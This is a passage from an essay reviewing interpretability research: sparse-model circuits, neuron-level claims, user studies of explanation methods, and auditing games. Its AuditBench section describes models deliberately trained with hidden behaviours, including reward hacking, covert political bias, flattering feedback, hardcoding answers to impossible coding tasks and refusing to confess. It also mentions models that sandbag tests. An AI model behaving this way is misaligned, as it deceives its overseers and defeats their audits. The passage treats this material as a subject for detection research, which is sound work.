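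To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it well while every other node was held at its average activation. A node is a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes information. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted code equally well. Performance on a task became much worse when they deleted its circuit and kept the rest of the model.

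The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that number determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

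Three circuits received close study, at about a day of a researcher's time each, and they become harder to isolate as the task gets harder:

| Task | What the circuit does | Edges connecting its main parts to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Closing a string** | Finds the opening quotation mark and copies its type | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| **Closing a nested list** | Averages a signal for open brackets, then applies a threshold | 283, plus 1,217 for components left out of the simple account |
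| **Tracking a variable's type** | Carries the variable's name to the place that sets its type, then looks it up | 100 |

The nested-list circuit led to a prediction that would have been hard to guess. The model averages over all the tokens so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. Two among 100 average 0.02, so the model should mistake the list for a flat one. The real model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. As predicted, an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also caused errors.

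Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, the sparse counterpart of a dense model that cost $10 million to train would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. Increasing the total size improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

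A later study looked at single weights instead of circuits. A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else for another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of the dense models it tested. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. This is reasonable because they do nothing, but it makes the share of interpretable parameters look large even before any nonzero weight has been explained.

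Rudin's third premise requires a readable model of similar accuracy at a cost people would accept, and neither study produced one. Sparse models aren't readable in her sense, because nobody can follow one from top to bottom as they would a list of four rules. After training, researchers still had to prune the model, label its parts and test the labels. The sparse design changes how well those methods work.

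Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second experiment, on predicting a colon at the end of a line, had a weaker effect. The first premise applies here too, because the sparse model is a stand-in for the dense one, as the journalists' model was for COMPAS. It is a better stand-in because researchers train it to match the dense model's internal activations as well as its outputs. They still have to show that the match holds in the cases they care about.

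### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in their AI Frontiers essay, doubt that any readable account of a large model could exist. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably make the model far smaller. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved "ages ago".

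Simple arithmetic supports part of this. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ kilobyte-long descriptions. A terabyte file is 8 trillion bits, so it can hold any of 2 to the power of 8 trillion sets of weights. If each set is given a kilobyte-long description, nearly all of them must share theirs with an enormous number of others. The real gap is smaller because trained weights are not arbitrary and many sets behave alike, but it is still unreasonable to expect a paragraph to replace a frontier model.

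A paragraph may still explain something about a language model even if it can't summarize the whole model. The method for looking up a name in a telephone directory can be described briefly, even though the directory's contents can't. A language model likewise has to store many facts, and an account of how it retrieves them could be much shorter than a list of them. Explanations also don't have to fit in one person's short-term memory. Engineers find and fix faults in an operating system by reading the relevant part of its source code, though none of them remembers all of it.

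Hinton's remark has a similar limit. Olah's team clearly explained how InceptionV1 detects curves, even though there are no simple rules for recognizing pedestrians in general.

The more serious objection, from Hendrycks and Hiscott, is that a shorter description keeps the common patterns and drops the exceptions, where many of the risks lie. Much of a model's size may exist to handle situations that no simple rule covers. The nested-list circuit is a small counterexample. A short account of its usual mechanism predicted its unusual failures, because that mechanism also caused them. If a model handles an exception through a separate pathway, a description of the usual one will not reveal it. Gao and colleagues themselves allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

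### Cammarata's claim that networks are "already clean"

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, takes a much more hopeful view. Cammarata worked on the Circuits articles at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Most researchers had come to think that single neurons were the wrong unit to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used sparse autoencoders because they did not regard the neuron as a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the evidence against interpreting single neurons.

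Cammarata's leading example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, long a standard illustration of polysemanticity. He says it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He attributes many other odd mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. One language neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes his conclusion that neurons function "more as control flow" than as nouns, meaning that a neuron often serves to let some signals through and block others.

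In 2023, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI counted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons as interpreted. In the essay, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main meaning, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

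The main problem with the 70% figure is that the two studies measured different things. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since the usual margin of error for 500 randomly chosen neurons is about 4 percentage points. In the 2023 project described in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron and gave it an auto-interpretability score. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, so even the 1.7% depends on the chosen cutoff. A neuron can have one main meaning and still be active in many places that a short description wouldn't predict. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is important work, warns in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Those two figures also come from different models.

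IBTimes UK reports in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. A determined reader can often find something in common among unrelated items, particularly with an AI system suggesting candidates. The V-shape label is more convincing because it also predicts which images should leave the neuron inactive. A stronger check on the percentages would be to give the same auditors neurons from a random network, or lists of texts drawn from several neurons at once, and see how often they still reported one main meaning.

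Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless alone but part of something dangerous when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and larger combinations are far more numerous. Cammarata expects the work to get easier over time, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. He also reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, but the technical paper that should contain those results and the methods has not yet appeared. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen preliminary. His boldest claim is that reading a network's own parts may be most of what interpretability needs, and he labels it "highly speculative".

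If the figures hold up, they weaken one part of the argument from complexity, the suspicion that a network's parts don't correspond to anything people can understand. A full explanation would still be long. At ten words per neuron, labels for GPT-2 XL would total about 3 million words, and GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards. People could use AI systems to search and combine those labels, but someone would then have to check the systems' work.

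### When a partial explanation is enough

A partial explanation is enough to support a claim that a model contains some mechanism, provided that researchers have tested the explanation. Researchers could tell from the account of the nested-list circuit that long lists would cause errors, even though most of the model remained unexplained. Partial explanations can also help researchers choose an experiment or find the cause of a known fault, because the result of the experiment or repair further tests the explanation.

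Controlling a behaviour requires a more complete explanation of it. Someone who claims that disabling a component will stop a model from giving dangerous instructions must know about every pathway that could produce them, but not about the model's unrelated behaviours. Similarly, an expert needs a complete account of a parole decision to show that it did not depend on race. Rudin's argument is strongest here, because a short list of rules provides such an account for every defendant and a post-hoc explanation of COMPAS does not.

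Claims that something is absent across all inputs are the hardest to establish. To show by inspection that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, researchers would have to rule out every mechanism that could produce one, including those that operate only in rare situations. Such a mechanism could be in an unexplained reconstruction error, in the few per cent of neurons that an audit fails to interpret, or in a combination of neurons that all have sensible labels.

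## Do findings that explanations fail their users apply to mechanistic interpretability?

An accurate explanation can still be useless to its reader. Researchers in explainable AI have tested whether explanations help people do tasks better, and most of the results have been disappointing.

These studies tested feature attributions and similar methods, not circuits or sparse autoencoders, so they are weak evidence about mechanistic work. But the question behind them, whether an explanation helps its user more than something simpler would, applies to any explanation. So far, mechanistic methods have sometimes helped in the search for a model's faults, but simpler methods have usually done at least as well.

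### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. They analysed 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In each test, a student saw explanations from one of five methods, such as LIME.

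One kind of test had four steps:

1. The student studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. The student predicted the model's output for a set of new examples.
3. The student studied the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. The student predicted the outputs for the new examples a second time.

Any improvement between steps 2 and 4 counted in favour of the explanations, although a second look at the same examples might also have helped. In the other kind of test, students saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input. They did this once without and once with an explanation of the original prediction. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, to prevent students from scoring well by just giving the correct answers.

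Without explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for film reviews and 71% for incomes. Explanations clearly helped in only two cases. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, and a method that compares the input with a typical example raised accuracy on altered inputs by 10 points. The typical-example method works only on models built for it, so its success does not show that anyone can explain a black box.

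Even these two results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal grouped their data once by dataset and once by type of test, and made ten comparisons each time. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.005, but the two p-values were 0.014 and 0.032. The negative results are uncertain too. For LIME on film reviews, the estimated change was 1 point, plus or minus about 10, so LIME may have helped without the study detecting it.

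The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the model's output correctly. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether an explanation helps people.

In one failed case, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method explained this with a rule that the word "bittersweet" is enough for a positive rating. The altered sentence had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", along with two other changes, and the model rated it as negative. The rule only covers sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it gave the students no basis for predicting the new rating. An incomplete circuit can likewise leave its reader unable to predict how the model will respond to a changed input.

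### Deciding whether to accept advice

Many users need to know whether to accept an AI system's answer. They don't need to predict it, because they can see it. Earlier experiments seemed to show that explanations help users decide, but they used AI systems that were much more accurate than people. In one of them, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI's help. The AI alone reached 87%, so leaving the decision to the AI would have been more accurate than having people make it with the AI's help.

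Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether a review of a beer or a book was positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words LIME picked out.

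On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference (88%), and explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. They did make people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

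A hypothetical example shows how this can leave the total unchanged. Suppose the AI is right in 84 of 100 cases. With only a confidence score, people answer 95% of those 84 correctly and 60% of the other 16, for a total of about 89 correct answers. If explanations raise the 95% to 97% and lower the 60% to 50%, the total is still about 89, but the people who receive wrong advice are worse off.

Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's preferred answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

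Poor explanations from LIME can't be the whole problem. In some conditions a researcher chose the highlighted phrases by hand, and for the logic questions the researchers wrote all the explanations, based on a test preparation book. These explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence score either. But they were arguments for an answer, not descriptions of what the AI had computed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an accurate description of the computation would help more, but it gives a reason to doubt that a clear and sensible explanation is enough.

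### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

Someone who checks a model before release often doesn't know what fault to look for. For instance, a model might estimate age from a hospital's tag on a hand X-ray instead of from the bones. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models with such faults by adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the signal to a clean image switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

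They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only some of the participants about possible faults of this kind. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
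| **Predictions only** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **SmoothGrad, a saliency map** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Concept activation** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Most influential training images** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning, because unwarned participants did not clearly reject the defective model. The median ratings allow a slightly milder reading. With two of the methods, these participants gave the defective model a 3 and the sound one a 4, so they hesitated without knowing why. The ratings are also rough, since warned participants who saw only predictions preferred the defective model to the sound one.

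Only concept activation led the typical participant to reject the defective model, and only after a warning. This method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "striped". Because it represents the concept as a direction in the network's activations, it is closer to mechanistic work than a saliency map is. But users can only test for concepts they think of.

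In a separate comparison without participants, saliency maps also produced false alarms, highlighting a tag even when the model did not use it. A user who trusted the map would reject a sound model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown faults and concludes, more favourably, that some may be effective.

### Doctors, patients and applicants

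Doctors may have to act on an explanation within minutes. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to earn justified trust or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. Later medical reviews raise similar concerns. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise, and warns that doctors may mistake a correlation found by the AI for a cause. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, adds that explanations are often unstable and have had too little clinical testing.

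Patients have different needs again. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm argue that, of the many kinds of explanation, current explainability methods don't provide those that serve patients' interests. A patient who asks why she should have an operation probably wants to know about her illness and her options, which a list of influential pixels doesn't explain.

European law also focuses on the person affected. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2025 on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a case about someone who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the company had to explain in an understandable way how it had used the applicant's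 personal data, and that a complex mathematical formula would not be enough. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision.

A diagram of 26 attention heads would fail the applicant for the same reason the formula would. Rudin's short list of rules would help them much more. A mechanistic finding might still help a regulator or an expert witness who investigates the system on the applicant's behalf.

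Ghassemi makes a similar distinction. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of her talks, says that explanations are suitable for auditing and monitoring AI systems to catch their flaws and biases. Her criticism therefore concerns a different use of explanations and does not rule out this one, which is the use most mechanistic researchers have in mind.

### What carries over from the user studies

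A defender of mechanistic interpretability could reply that its users are mostly researchers and auditors, so evidence about doctors and loan applicants is irrelevant. This reply works against the legal and medical criticisms but is weaker against the experiments. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, a 2026 study of health apps, notes that LIME, SHAP and similar methods are designed mainly for developers and data scientists. About half of the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had trained a machine learning model, and their task was one an auditor would do, deciding whether a model was fit for release.

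The better reply is that the studies tested other methods. LIME's failure to help a student predict a film review classifier's output doesn't show whether a circuit would have helped. A latent that responds to hospital tags might give an auditor an idea of what to test, just as CLIP's neurons gave researchers the idea for the labelled apple test.

Findings that explanations fail their users are a reason to test mechanistic methods on users rather than assume the result. The existing user studies suggest that researchers should measure whether users succeed at a task, not whether they like the explanation, and should compare them with users who have only a simple alternative, such as a confidence score. If the explanation is supposed to reveal unknown faults, the users must not know the fault in advance. High auto-interpretability scores can't replace such a test, because random networks can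 get them too.

### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

The closest mechanistic counterpart to the experiment on dog-breed classifiers is an auditing game, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden fault and other people try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams in a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues discovered a model's hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its training is scored. In another game, by Taylor and colleagues, access to models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

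These results show that people can sometimes find a hidden fault, and that studying behaviour alone can miss one. But four teams are too few to say with much confidence how much any one tool contributed, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the search as often as needed. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigating agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It ended each search with ten guesses and succeeded if another language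 model judged that any of them matched the hidden behaviour.

Some tools use only the model's input and output. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. With user sampling, it makes the model write the user's next message, and with text completion, it makes the model continue a plain document. In the "assisted" versions of these tools, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Other tools use the model's internals, including a program that describes activations in words, a sparse autoencoder, and steering vectors, which push the activations in a chosen direction such as honesty.

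| Tool available to the agent | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| **Chat only** | 35.5% |
| **Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted** | 34.5–35.0% |
| **Prefilling, assisted** | 51.6% |
| **User sampling, assisted** | 53.2% |
| **Text completion, assisted** | 58.0% |
| **Steering towards honesty** | 22.3% |

The internal tools did worse than the best outside tools, by an amount that depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. The easiest type of model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On this type, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, they averaged nearly 4 percentage points less than chat alone. The sparse autoencoder helped little on any type of model.

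The autoencoder did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 searches with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder. Latents related to regulation and criticism of government had led it to ask about AI policy. But two of the assisted outside tools each succeeded in 15 searches, and the tool that describes activations in words succeeded in 14. A comparison with chat alone would have exaggerated the autoencoder's value.

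In other cases the tool returned the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder returned latents about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty, by contrast, often produced confessions to faults they did not have. The agent wasted time on these, much as a misleading saliency map might lead someone to reject a sound model.

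The comparison somewhat favoured the assisted outside tools, which tried many prompts and could follow hints from the agent, while the autoencoder tool analysed activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts made a hidden behaviour relevant, the autoencoder may have had nothing to find. The unassisted outside tools did no better than chat, which suggests that help with prompts accounts for much of the assisted tools' success. A fairer test would run the autoencoder on the same varied prompts.

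Sheshadri and colleagues mention further limits. They deliberately gave their models narrow faults, which may be easier to find than faults that develop during ordinary training, and their main results come from a single base model. The investigator was also an AI system, so the experiment can't show whether human experts would interpret latents better or be just as likely to miss their significance.

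### Comparison with simple baselines

Researchers were calling for tests like these before any were run. *EIS XIII* (2024), a critical review of Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders, criticized the research for relying on selected examples and not showing that autoencoders were "helpful and competitive" for finding and fixing faults. "Competitive" is the harder standard, since a helpful method may still not be worth using if others work better.

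Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied that standard in 2025, in the study of harmful intent that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite against sparse autoencoders. The test included messages unlike those in the training data. The simple baseline that won was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and treats a high total as a sign of harm:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ + b

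Here the h's are the activations at one place in the model, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. A probe on a sparse autoencoder uses the same kind of formula, with the latents' values in place of the h's.

The autoencoder probes may have lost because of reconstruction error. If a model represents harmful intent partly in what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, no choice of weights on the latents will recover that part.

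The result counts against the claim that breaking activations into latents makes them more useful for this task. It does not support studying only inputs and outputs, because the winning probe also reads the model's internals. The probe does not explain how the model recognises harm. The comparison did not test whether the latents help anyone understand the model better, and such understanding could still matter when a probe fails and someone has to find out why.

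Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found the same pattern over a wider range of uses. Autoencoders at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and detecting errors in datasets, but simple methods without autoencoders gave similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being repeatedly misled by good early results that disappeared once they had looked hard enough for a strong baseline. They say they wanted autoencoders to win, so they are less likely to have been biased against the method.

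Researchers have made similar comparisons for steering, which means changing a model's internals to control what it writes. On the AxBench benchmark, even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders. A later reply reported that autoencoders can outperform such baselines. Both results may be correct if success depends on how researchers choose and use the latents. But people can control a model's output without knowing how the model works, so a win on AxBench would not settle whether the latents explain anything.

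Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, try to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that autoencoders may be a poor way to act on a known concept, such as harmful intent, but are particularly good at discovering concepts nobody had thought of. This distinction is reasonable, and it fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that concept activation only works when the user already knows what to ask about. Linear probes have the same limitation, because someone must first label examples of the concept.

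The evidence for Peng and colleagues' argument is still thin. In AuditBench, the agent was looking for unknown behaviours, and the autoencoder helped it little overall. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods did about as well as autoencoders at finding spurious correlations, which is also a discovery task. The case of the model biased against AI regulation fits the argument best, because the latents pointed to a topic that the agent had rarely raised. Peng and colleagues could strengthen their argument by showing that autoencoders reveal faults that a helper model with many varied prompts misses.

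### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

The DeepMind team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, then applied the same reasoning to interpretability as a whole. In late 2025 it announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models and would measure its progress by performance on practical tasks. Barez and colleagues call this approach "pragmatic interpretability" and list it as one of six orientations in the field, including an "ambitious" one that still aims at complete understanding.

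The practical approach is attractive because a researcher who has to beat a linear probe or a well-chosen prompt will soon notice when a method adds nothing. User studies provided the same check on explainable AI methods, though often years after the methods had come into wide use.

The task used to test an interpretability tool is usually a proxy for the real problem, which weakens the test. Researchers cannot yet test whether a tool would catch deception in a future, more capable model, so they test it on models in which they have planted faults. Barez and colleagues list the question of how well such proxies represent the real problem among the field's open problems. AuditBench shows the danger, since the internal tools helped on one type of model and did harm on another, and nobody knows which type a future model will resemble.

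A researcher may also study a network to learn how it computes something, with no user in mind. The account of the induction head, for example, would be worth having even if no auditor ever used it. User studies are not a fair objection to that kind of work, but they become relevant when someone says it will make models safer or decisions better.

### Mechanistic explanations for doctors

Some people propose giving mechanistic explanations to the same readers whom saliency maps have failed to help. In *Beyond Explainability*, a commentary for radiologists, Khosravi recommends sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs as an improvement on heat maps. He notes that a heat map over a hip joint does not show whether the model is judging the width of the joint or the shape of the bone. He thinks the transparency of the mechanistic methods may be essential for building the trust that clinical use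 requires.

His main example comes from Anthropic's research on attribution graphs. A language model reads about a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain on the upper right side of her abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. Asked to name one more symptom to ask about, it suggests problems with her vision. The attribution graph connects the details of the case to a group of latents for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and connects those latents to other symptoms of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia latents, the model switched to a disorder of the bile ducts and suggested asking about loss of appetite.

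Khosravi calls this "causal understanding", and the intervention does show that the model gave its advice because it internally represented pre-eclampsia. But that is not evidence about the patient, who may have a different condition. A doctor who reads the graph as support for the diagnosis makes much the same mistake as one who reads a correlation as a cause, and the evidence from the intervention could make that mistake more tempting.

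The user studies' findings apply much more directly here, because the reader and the decision are the same as in those studies. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people accept wrong advice more often, and that explanations written by people did not remove the problem. A graph that leads step by step from symptoms to a diagnosis closely resembles these explanations. It might help if the model relied on something absurd, such as the typeface of the referral letter, because the doctor could see that, but if the model made a plausible mistake, the graph would look plausible too.

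Khosravi also suggests using the methods to audit models, for instance by checking whether a latent for a collapsed lung agrees with what radiologists see in the scans. Ghassemi would presumably accept this use, and auditors can compare it with simpler checks. But Khosravi cites no experiment in which doctors made better decisions with an attribution graph than without one. Such an experiment could follow Bansal and colleagues' design. All the doctors would see the same cases with the model's advice and confidence, and half of them would also see the graph. The cases would have to include enough wrong advice to show whether the graph helps doctors reject it. Until someone runs this experiment, the results for saliency maps and written explanations are the best available guide to what would happen.
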